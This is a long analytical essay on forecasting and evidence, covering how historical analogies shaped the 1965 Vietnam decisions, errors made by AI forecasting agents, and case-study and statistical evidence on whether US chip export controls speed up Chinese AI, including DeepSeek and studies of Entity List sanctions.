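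### Korea and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

Surveys can't show how officials reason when they are making decisions about war. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong uses archival records to study the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He asks whether historical analogies shaped those decisions or merely helped to win support for them.

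Khong argues that officials used analogies to work out what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake and which options would succeed. They relied most on the comparison with Korea. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist takeover, as they had in 1950, but also that pushing too hard against North Vietnam could bring China into the war. That fits President Johnson's choice of a large ground force and gradual bombing without an invasion of the North. The comparison with Munich explained why officials thought they had to resist, but it would have fitted a much more aggressive war equally well.

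Officials also made these comparisons in private, where they had no public to persuade. Private comparisons are much better evidence of the analogies' influence on them than speeches are, though an official can also use history to win over colleagues.

The main alternative to the Korean analogy was the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, examined the comparison in a memo of 30 June 1965, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*. He wrote that France had been a colonial power with a divided public, unstable governments and seven years of war behind it. The US was helping a government that had asked for it, and 62% of Americans approved of how the president was handling the crisis. Bundy concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

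Many of those differences were real, but much of the contrast came from the choice of dates. The memo compared France at the end of a long war with the US near the start of its ground war. A long war can use up public support and military options, so the fact that the US still had both in 1965 was weak evidence that it would avoid France's fate. A comparison with France in the late 1940s would have been fairer.

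The next day, George Ball, the under secretary of state, urged Johnson to negotiate. In *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned that "no one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong", however many troops the US sent. Ball had also attacked the Korean analogy the year before, pointing out that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. Other officials kept using the Korean analogy despite these objections, but Bundy's list of differences was enough for them to dismiss the French one. Tetlock found the same uneven standard in how experts treated near misses.

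The American failure in Vietnam makes Ball look wiser than the evidence available in 1965 justifies. But the uneven standard is a fault regardless of the outcome, and it appears in documents that officials wrote before they knew how the war would end.

### AI agents and broken patterns

Strategists can now put such questions to AI agents, which search for evidence and return a probability with reasons. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, looked at forecasts by agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes how such forecasts can go wrong.

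One question was whether the EU Council would amend the European Union's nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had already amended them in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment in each of two runs. No amendment came until March 2026. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul timed to a mid-October deadline, so the Council had no reason to act again that year.

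The agent had found this out and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the possibility of a long pause because that "contradicts established patterns". Even without this information, 95% was too high, because four hits out of four give an 83% chance of a fifth under Laplace's formula.

In another case, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. The peso recovered after an election six days later and ended about 5% down. The agent also gave only a 25% chance that turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. The race was far more competitive than the earlier ones, and turnout was 2.2 million.

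FutureSearch selected these cases because the agent failed, so they can't show how often it fails. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 1,000 forecasts at 95% would still be wrong about 50 times, which is more than enough to compile a list of failures. The two runs on Iran drew on the same history, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures. FutureSearch's author has seen this error more often than its opposite, which is a useful impression but not a measurement.

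The examples also don't show that agents should generally trust past patterns less. Tetlock's experts were less accurate than simple rules that only extended past patterns. An agent that abandoned a pattern whenever it found a plausible reason to might avoid the Iran mistake but make many new ones. To find out whether agents should trust patterns less, someone would have to score all of an agent's forecasts, then change its instructions and score it again on new questions.

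fp21 gives some measured results, though AI has advanced a great deal since. In a 2023 competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts of 12 language models scored about as well as the human crowd. In a 2025 competition, an AI system called ManticAI came eighth in a field made up largely of amateurs, and superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI systems. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 4.6, and they may not share its faults.

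Someone using an agent can ask it what caused the pattern and whether that cause still exists. For example, if Beijing retaliated against earlier controls to gain leverage before a summit, the pattern may end once the summit is over. The answer needs checking, because the agent in the Iran case had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight.

### Asking for a record

AI agents and good columnists can both give fluent reasons for almost any probability. Journalists also tend to prefer decisive experts with one big idea to cautious ones who draw on many, so the experts the public hears most often are not necessarily the most accurate. A forecaster's record on similar questions is a better guide to their accuracy than their fluency or prominence.

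Even a short record can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose a commentator has made ten separate predictions with 90% confidence, and is either well calibrated or as overconfident as Friedman's officials, who were right 57% of the time when they were 90% confident. If six of the ten predictions come true, the odds that the commentator is overconfident rise 22-fold, and if all ten come true, the odds that the commentator is well calibrated rise 96-fold. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly better one takes many more predictions.

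A forecaster's record should cover questions similar in kind and time span to the forecast being judged. Success at predicting next month's licensing decisions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the state of China's chip industry in 2032. An AI system's record should also come from the same model with the same tools. The events must have happened after the system made its forecasts, or at least after its training data ended and with later news blocked from its searches. Otherwise, the system may have looked up the answers or learned them in training.

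Historians could build a forecasting record too. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose that scholars write down what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are, then score themselves when the archives open. An analyst who believes that Washington suspended the affiliates rule because of Chinese retaliation could predict what reasons officials gave in internal memos. Some of those memos may stay closed for decades, but leaks, memoirs and testimony to Congress could partly answer the question sooner.

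## The case-study argument that chip controls backfire

The best-known claim of a recurring pattern in AI geopolitics is that restricting China's access to chips speeds up Chinese AI development. People argue for it mainly from case studies, above all the release of one Chinese model in January 2025. They often conflate it with two weaker claims, that Chinese companies made progress despite the controls and that the controls reduced American companies' sales. Both could be true even if the controls did nothing to help China. The stronger claim is true only if Chinese AI is more advanced than it would have been without the controls.

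### DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, according to *DeepSeek is open-access and the next AI disrupter for radiology*, a review for doctors. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through problems step by step. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in October 1957 and led the US to create NASA the following year.

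Investors were reacting largely to the low reported cost of training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The reasoning training added little to that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 198 hours on 512 H800s for an experimental version, another 80 hours for R1 itself, and 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At the same rent, the total is about $295,000, close to the $294,000 DeepSeek later announced.

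The H800 existed because of a gap in the American rules. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to Congress, CSIS researcher Allen (2025) explains that the October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. Instead, Nvidia slowed the connections on chips it already made, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the new chips until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products in China in the year between.

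Whether DeepSeek also had banned chips is still in dispute. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including at least 10,000 H100s. NSDPI (2025), a policy paper from the University of Virginia, calls reports of 50,000 chips unsubstantiated. Allen points out that DeepSeek would have good reason to hide illegal chips, but also that V3's design suits the H800 so well that the company very probably used it.

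### Opposite lessons within days

On 29 January 2025, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. It reasoned that engineers with plenty of chips have little need to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more of the best hardware. It summarized this argument as "Scarcity fosters innovation". It also anticipated a time when China could make its own advanced chips and would have both ample computing power and efficient methods.

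A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) used the same episode to argue for tighter controls. It gave three replies to the backfire argument. First, efficiency gains are normal in AI, and American companies make them too. Second, a shortage of chips may encourage more efficient use of them, but it also limits experiments. Third, the controls had not had time to work, since DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the first rules and its H800s before the gap in those rules was closed.

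RAND adds that if less computing power produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. This reply is weak because it addresses only the claim that having fewer chips is better overall. Brookings could still be right that a shortage makes engineers use computing power more efficiently, even if it slows them down in other ways.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the controls with different alternatives. Brookings compares the 2022 controls with looser ones or none, while RAND compares them with rules that would have blocked the H800 from the start. Both could be right if leaky controls push companies to economise on chips but leave them enough to succeed, while tight controls would leave them too few.

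The Sputnik label also fits R1 poorly. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, reserves the term for an event in which China overtakes the US. It suggests this could happen if Chinese companies put AI to use across the economy much more effectively, or if they made a breakthrough in a different kind of AI. R1 met neither condition. Allen rates DeepSeek's models of January 2025 as comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer, and thinks the press coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement. Allen also thinks some of the excitement arose because people could read the model's reasoning, which users of free chatbots had not seen before.

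By July 2026 the usual version of the story had become more modest. Fortune (2026) wrote that the breakthrough showed Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley "despite US export restrictions", which is much easier to defend than the claim that they could compete because of those restrictions.

### Satellites, encryption and drones

Supporters of the backfire claim also cite older episodes. James Lewis lists six in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, where he is a fellow, and calls them "a pattern that stretches over decades". He concludes that chip controls will likely strengthen China's AI and chip industry.

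| What Washington restricted | Outcome that Lewis counts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools, in the 1980s | American toolmakers went out of business, leaving the US dependent on foreign suppliers | Lost US sales |
| Satellites and their components, after 1997 | European suppliers replaced American ones, and China carried on with its own Long March rockets | Lost US sales |
| Encryption software, until 1999 | Foreign companies displaced American ones until the restrictions ended | Lost US sales |
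| Fast computers and processors, in the 1990s | China invested more in its chip industry, which now ranks third in the world by production | The rival's capability |
| Satellites for commercial imagery | Foreign companies built small, adequate alternatives and took the market | Lost US sales |
| Drones for Turkey | Turkey built its own, such as the Bayraktar, and became a competitor | The buyer's capability and lost US sales |

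Four of the six mainly concern American companies' business. Those losses are real, and they were large in the satellite industry. The American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls. But if China buys from a European company instead of an American one, it is no more capable than it would have been with the American product.

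The satellite case contains some evidence against the strong claim. Before the ban, China launched American satellites on its own rockets, and Lewis says that China used this work to improve the rockets. Its launch industry therefore gained from the trade that the controls ended. The industry improved both before and after the ban, so its progress alone can't show whether the ban sped it up or slowed it down.

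Encryption is the most informative case on how controls affect sales because the policy changed in both directions. American companies were losing ground under the restrictions and came to dominate after Washington lifted them. The Internet boom of the same years may explain part of the recovery. Lewis does not say whether the restrictions made any adversary better at encryption.

The drone case fits the backfire mechanism best, since Turkey could not buy the drones it wanted and built good ones of its own. However, Turkey is a NATO ally, and the US and its partners didn't coordinate to cut off the equipment it needed. Lewis also blames the refusal to sell for the growth of Israeli and Chinese drone makers, but doesn't show that either industry began for that reason.

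The fast-computer case is the closest to chip controls, because those controls also targeted China and restricted almost the same product. But Lewis offers no estimate of how much Beijing would have invested in chips if American computers had been freely available.

Lewis chose these episodes to illustrate a harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often controls cause it. The list includes one success, the protection of designs for military jet engine parts, where Washington guarded the manufacturing knowledge as well as the products. Lewis also accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but considers these effects too small to justify the damage to American industry. That is an argument against export controls, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they speed up the opponent's progress.

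### What CoCom did to the Soviet Union

The longest-running precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the US, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The restricted goods included computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from its history.

One lesson drawn from Cold War export controls is that lists of controlled goods grow. The Soviet military drew on civilian industry, presidents used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and politicians feared looking weak, so by the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controls for ordinary personal computers. Another lesson is that the target finds ways around the controls. About a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s, and companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviets the milling machines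 they used to make their submarines quieter. The last lesson is that controls divide allies. When Washington extended its sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies, European governments told the companies to ignore them.

The measures of Soviet capability that Lind and Mastanduno report suggest that the embargo slowed Soviet technology, and none of these lessons is that it sped it up. The economist Philip Hanson judged that CoCom "probably" held back Soviet military technology. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Officials who ran the controls had an interest in believing that they worked, but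 the last estimate hardly made the controls look good. If it is even roughly right, Western technology helped the Soviets a great deal when they got it, so withholding it presumably hurt them.

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, cover much of the same smuggling and conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they also call its results mixed and expect controls on China to achieve less. The two studies differ mostly in their definition of success. CoCom's embargo leaked for 45 years, so it failed if the aim was to deny the Soviets the technology, but it could still have succeeded in keeping them behind.

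Both studies also report that the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it acquired. In one case, Soviet plant managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Chinese companies are far better at absorbing technology, which is why Lind and Mastanduno think that controls on China may speed up innovation there. But they infer this from recent examples, including DeepSeek and a 2023 Huawei phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. CoCom is not a second, independent case of controls speeding up innovation. Lewis's article also covers the machine tools and satellites, so adding the two sources' cases together would count some episodes twice.

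### Tracing DeepSeek's efficiency to its causes

Since so much depends on DeepSeek, it is worth applying process tracing to it. The accounts predict different things.

| Question | If the controls drove DeepSeek's efficiency | If something else did |
|---|---|---|
| When did the efficiency work begin? | After October 2022 | Earlier |
| Why did the engineers choose their methods? | To get round limits that the controls created | To save money, like developers elsewhere |
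| Which chips did they use? | Chips that the controls had made scarcer or worse | Chips bought before the rules tightened |
| When did China adopt its policy of self-reliance? | In response to the controls | Years before them |

DeepSeek's engineers were designing for economy before the ban. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips that they built in 2021, using a cheaper version of the chip and a simpler network than Nvidia's standard system. Each machine delivered about 83% of the standard system's performance at 60% of the price, and the whole cluster cost about half as much. An and colleagues attribute the design to cost and energy use. They wrote this three years later, but the hardware was chosen before the ban. Allen adds that trading firms like High-Flyer routinely look for unorthodox ways to get more out of their data centres.

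This rules out the simplest version of the backfire account, in which the controls started DeepSeek's search for efficiency. The controls may still have intensified that search. Two of V3's main techniques appeared in its predecessor, V2, after the controls began. One compresses the data that a model keeps in memory as it writes. The other, called mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only some of them at a time, so V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Both techniques save money on any chip, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits them with cutting DeepSeek's running costs enough to set off a price war among Chinese developers. An and colleagues trace the industry's move to mixture of experts to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developers faced no export controls.

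*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, contains better evidence for the backfire account. They write that Nvidia reduced the H800's connections to other chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second "for regulatory compliance". To compensate, the engineers fitted each machine with eight fast network cards. In training they also avoided tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips, because it works badly over slow connections. The paper is close to the smoking-gun memo in the invented case of the Chinese carmaker.

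Some adaptations in the paper are better evidence than others. V3 also limits how many machines each piece of text can be sent to, which reduces traffic between machines, but the controls had slowed the links inside each machine. With an unrestricted H100, the difference in speed between the two kinds of link would have been larger, and engineers would have had at least as much reason to use this method.

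The workarounds show that the controls changed DeepSeek's methods, but the strong claim also requires that the controls put the company ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we would see such workarounds if that were true. The chance is about as high if the controls held DeepSeek back and its engineers recovered part of the loss. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is then about 1, so even a vivid description of the workarounds gives little reason to favor either one.

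Other details in the paper suggest that DeepSeek lost computing capacity. Up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 had to handle communication instead of calculation during training. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Zhao and colleagues do not name the policies, though American export controls are the obvious candidate.

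The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also called "the embargo on high-end chips" the main constraint, according to RAND. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes, circulated in July 2026, in which Liang attributes all of China's gap with the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had not confirmed that the minutes were genuine, and a founder who is raising money to buy computing power has reason to stress the need for it. The company's use of its money is stronger evidence that it doesn't consider scarcity good for it. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in May 2026 and, as Fortune reports, was soon seeking more, partly to expand its computing capacity.

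The record on chips also favours the rival accounts. DeepSeek acknowledged in September 2025 that it had used A100s to prepare for R1, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s arrived before they were banned. R1 is therefore evidence about the leaky rules of 2022 and little evidence about those of October 2023. RAND says that the H800 matched the H100's performance. If so, DeepSeek barely suffered from scarcity when it trained V3. Scarcity then wouldn't explain much of its success, and that success wouldn't show that well-designed controls fail.

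China's policy of chip self-reliance goes back at least to the national plan of 2006, and FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) adds a state chip fund set up in 2014 and the *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, campaigns for tight controls, but these dates are not in dispute. Allen notes that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has produced 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the first Biden controls on chipmaking equipment. Earlier restrictions had already kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC was already working under some controls. The self-reliance policy is a much better rival explanation for SMIC's progress than for R1, because a state policy of making chips at home explains little about a hedge fund's AI company that trained its models on American chips.

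General progress in AI explains more of V3's low cost. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months for twelve years, which makes 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked V3 against known relationships between a model's size, its training data and its cost. Those relationships predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The low cost was about what researchers should have expected for a model of V3's design.

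A defender of the backfire claim can argue that the controls will backfire in the long run, because skills learned under scarcity last and will be more useful when China has plenty of chips, as Brookings argued. This may be true, but the defender needs to give a date by which the gains should outweigh the losses. The defender also has to account for DeepSeek having published its methods, which American companies can use on many more chips.

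### How often a Chinese breakthrough follows anyway

Commentators often present a new Chinese model as a response to the latest control because it came soon afterwards. If notable models appear at random, on average once every *m* months, the chance of at least one in the *t* months after any given date is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If events that could be read as a response to chip controls occur at random, on average once every two months, the chance of at least one within six months of a new control is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A control announced on a random date would therefore nearly always be followed by an apparent response.

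The two-month figure is an assumption, but a count can replace it. Zhao and colleagues' introduction, written in May 2025, names five Chinese models among the important releases in the 17 months since the start of 2024: Qwen2.5, V3, R1, Seed1.5-Thinking and Qwen3. Lind and Mastanduno mention three more that Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance released at around the same time as R1. A stricter count might include only V3 and R1.

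| Models counted, January 2024 to May 2025 | Average gap | Chance of at least one within six months of any date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (V3 and R1) | 8.5 months | 51% |
| 5 (Zhao and colleagues' list) | 3.4 months | 83% |
| 8 (with the three others) | 2.1 months | 94% |

On the middle count, even if a theory guaranteed a notable model within six months of every control, each correct prediction would give it a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.83, or about 1.2. The formula somewhat overstates the chance of a release within six months, because real releases cluster (V3 and R1 came out 25 days apart), which leaves longer gaps between clusters.

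The actual dates are a bigger problem for the claim. R1 appeared more than 27 months after the October 2022 controls and 15 months after the October 2023 controls, so it falls outside a six-month window for both. A window long enough to include R1 would almost certainly include some notable model. At the middle rate, the chance of at least one is 99% in 15 months and higher in 27. Even if models appeared half as often in the earlier years, the chance for 27 months would be about 98%.

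Washington did tighten controls just before both models came out, restricting high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. DeepSeek released V3 on the 26th of that month and R1 in January. But the new rules can't have caused V3. Training it on 2,048 chips took about 57 days, so DeepSeek must have started by the end of October, with chips it had owned for at least a year. Timing alone isn't enough to show that controls backfired. By that standard, CoCom's export controls backfired too, because the Soviets launched Sputnik eight years after CoCom began.

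Someone who believes the claim could rightly point out that R1 was an unusual release, because models that wipe $600 billion off a company's value appear far less often than every few months. But a fall in share prices measures how surprised investors were, and a model six months behind the best can surprise them.

This test cannot show whether the controls had an effect. Every month in the count falls after October 2022, so if the controls made Chinese companies release good models more often, the base rate already includes that increase. The count shows only that a model's appearance soon after a control is almost worthless as evidence. To measure the controls' effect, an analyst needs firm-level or patent data to compare companies that the controls hit hard with similar companies that they did not.

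## What statistical studies find about export controls

Economists have compared companies in this way for two American policies, a 2007 rule on goods with military uses and the Entity List. Most use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a Chinese company loses its American supplier and its patent applications then rise from 10 a year to 16. This looks like a backfire. But if similar companies that kept their suppliers went from 10 to 14 over the same years, losing the supplier explains only about two of the six extra patents:

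(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the policy, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

Comparing companies affected by export controls with unaffected ones can easily mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks at 30 chip companies in the US and allied countries. Those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research and development (R&D) in the following two years than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. If both groups would otherwise have raised R&D spending at the same rate, restrictions on sales to China added 41 percentage points to R&D growth. A more plausible explanation,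 which CSIS suggests, is that the affected companies gained most from the AI boom because they sold what AI data centres needed.

### The 2007 rule

In 2006, BIS proposed restricting exports to China under 77 product codes, all for goods with both civilian and military uses. After public comments, it reviewed the products' military value, how much the US exported and whether other countries sold them. It dropped 18 codes and restricted the other 59 in June 2007.

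Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied about 10,400 Chinese companies, comparing those that had imported any of the 59 restricted products with those that had imported only products under the dropped codes. Both groups had bought goods that Washington considered restricting, so they should be more alike than importers and non-importers.

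Relative to the comparison group, affected companies' imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the US and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up for the loss. R&D spending rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Applications rose both in the restricted technologies (65.1%) and in others (41.6%). The affected companies and the comparison group had shown no sign of diverging before 2007.

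This is the best statistical evidence for the backfire claim, though some of it is fragile. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D did not. Another method, which could use only companies with complete records, gave estimates of similar size, but the rise in total patents was not statistically distinguishable from zero, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample.

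The restricted products also differed in type from the dropped ones. Their largest category was electrical machinery, which includes the semiconductors covered by China's 2006 self-sufficiency plan, so state support could explain part of the response. But private companies accounted for most of the response, and it remained after matching that took industry into account, so state support is unlikely to explain all of it.

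The most striking result is that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361%. But they started from almost nothing, and the increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or about 90 a year across 1,321 companies. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. A company that had learned to make a restricted product by then was more likely to appear as a supplier, so the sample may partly select for companies whose patenting had increased.

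### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List names particular organisations, so researchers can compare sanctioned companies with others in China. Two studies that compared their patents got opposite results.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 sanctioned companies in an international patent database. Their main analysis matches each company sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with one in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Sanctioned companies' patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to those of their matches, or by 14.0% when frequently cited patents counted for more. The fall came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such ties filed somewhat more patents than before. The sanctions may therefore have reduced patenting more by disrupting work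 with American inventors than by cutting off American goods.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found a large increase in patents at 30 sanctioned companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. They reported an increase of about 66%, but they read a rise of 0.66 in the natural logarithm as a percentage, and a rise of that size is an increase of about 94%.

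Zhang and colleagues compared the sanctioned companies with nearly every other company on the exchanges outside finance. Before the sanctions, the sanctioned companies were larger and typically filed more than three times as many patents. The study found no significant difference between the two groups' earlier trends, but a test with 30 companies can easily miss a difference. Demand for Chinese technology might have lifted the sanctioned companies above the average even without the sanctions.

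Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also studied companies on Chinese stock exchanges, from 2015 to 2022, but matched them on productivity, capital, state ownership and subsidies. They found no significant change in R&D spending. Total assets fell by about 6% in the year of the sanction, which could explain why earlier studies found that companies became more research-intensive. A company that spends 6 million yuan on R&D and has assets of 100 million has an R&D intensity of 6%. If its assets fall to 94 million and its spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 6.4%. But with a second method, the fall in assets was not significant either, so this explanation is uncertain.

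They also found that government subsidies to sanctioned companies rose by about 23% in the first year. Without that money, R&D might have fallen. A supporter of the backfire claim could count the subsidies as part of China's response, but the subsidies did not measurably increase research over the short period studied.

Sanctions seem to harm companies' business much more than their patents. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that sanctions reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, on average, over the following years. It found no significant change in solvency, so the companies shrank without becoming noticeably more likely to fail. However, only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had enough financial data, including at least three years of results after the sanction. This requirement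 excluded companies that collapsed within two years and companies that stopped publishing accounts because they had found state funding, so the missing companies could bias the results in either direction.

| Study | Companies affected | Comparison group | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods restricted in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
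| Cao and colleagues | Companies sanctioned in 2013–2019 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent histories | From 2006 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 sanctioned companies on stock exchanges | Nearly all other non-financial companies on the exchanges | 2017–2022 | Patents up 66% as reported, about 94% as recalculated |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Sanctioned companies on stock exchanges | Companies with similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
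| Albertson and colleagues | 149 sanctioned companies | Companies in the same industries, weighted for similarity | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how Washington chooses which companies to sanction. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be sanctioned. Such companies might have pulled ahead of the average Chinese company anyway, which would look like a benefit of the sanctions. The two Entity List studies that matched companies before measuring innovation found a fall in patents and no change in R&D, while Zhang and colleagues, who did not match them, found a large rise. This is a reason to give their estimate less weight. But Liu and colleagues had a good comparison group and still found a backfire, so careful matching doesn't always remove that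 result.

The studies agree more about suppliers. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, report that sanctions hurt the targeted companies and the downstream companies that depend on their technology, while upstream companies became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues, who traced the links through patent citations, also found that patents rose modestly upstream and fell downstream. These results and the 2007 study's findings on suppliers fit CSIS's account of how Chinese chip suppliers gained customers. None of these studies calculates the net effect on China, which depends on whether the suppliers' gains exceed their customers' losses.

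Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of technical ability. A company may file fewer patents because it has lost the market where it needed protection, even if its engineers are as capable as before. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that this happened to Chinese technology companies that had relied on American customers. A company may also file more patents because it has to redesign parts it used to buy. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel" and find that decoupling led Chinese companies to patent more but profit less. Zhang and colleagues' finding that patents rose is therefore compatible with Albertson and colleagues' finding that revenue fell. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

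The studies also cover different periods. The 2007 study ends in 2013, and the sanctions in Cao and colleagues' main analysis end in 2019. The data used by Zhang and colleagues and by Hayakawa and Yang end less than three months after the first AI chip rules of October 2022. Only Albertson and colleagues have much data from after that month, and they study company finances rather than technology.

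### Copies of AI code

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) look more directly at AI in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied projects related to large language models into their own accounts. Around four US policy events between 2022 and 2024, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 (one extra copy every seven weeks) for the series they associate with China and by 0.012 for the one they associate with the US. Jin and colleagues consider this consistent with Chinese developers turning to open AI software as access to chips became less certain.

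The evidence for this is weak because the study inferred where each copy was made from the time of day. It assigned copies made in 18 of the 24 hours to China and the rest to the US. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time. If the study uses those times, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the American morning.

Copying would probably have risen after two of the four events whatever Washington had done. DeepSeek released V3 in the weeks after the December 2024 controls, and the seven days before the October 2022 rules almost coincided with China's National Day holiday, after which people went back to work. Jin and colleagues also compare AI projects with other software, which should remove most of a holiday effect but not the effect of a new AI model. Another of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking and was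 not an export control.

Even if Chinese developers made all the extra copies, that would show interest in open AI software, not that Chinese AI had improved. Many of the projects that Chinese developers copied were American.

### Many companies, few episodes

Liu and colleagues studied thousands of companies but only one rule. The large sample makes their estimate of that rule's effect more precise, but it provides little evidence about how much effects vary from one rule to another.

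Let *s* be the standard error of a study's estimate, which shrinks as the number of companies grows. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one policy to the next. If someone uses the estimate from one policy to predict the effect of another, the typical error is

√(s² + 2τ²)

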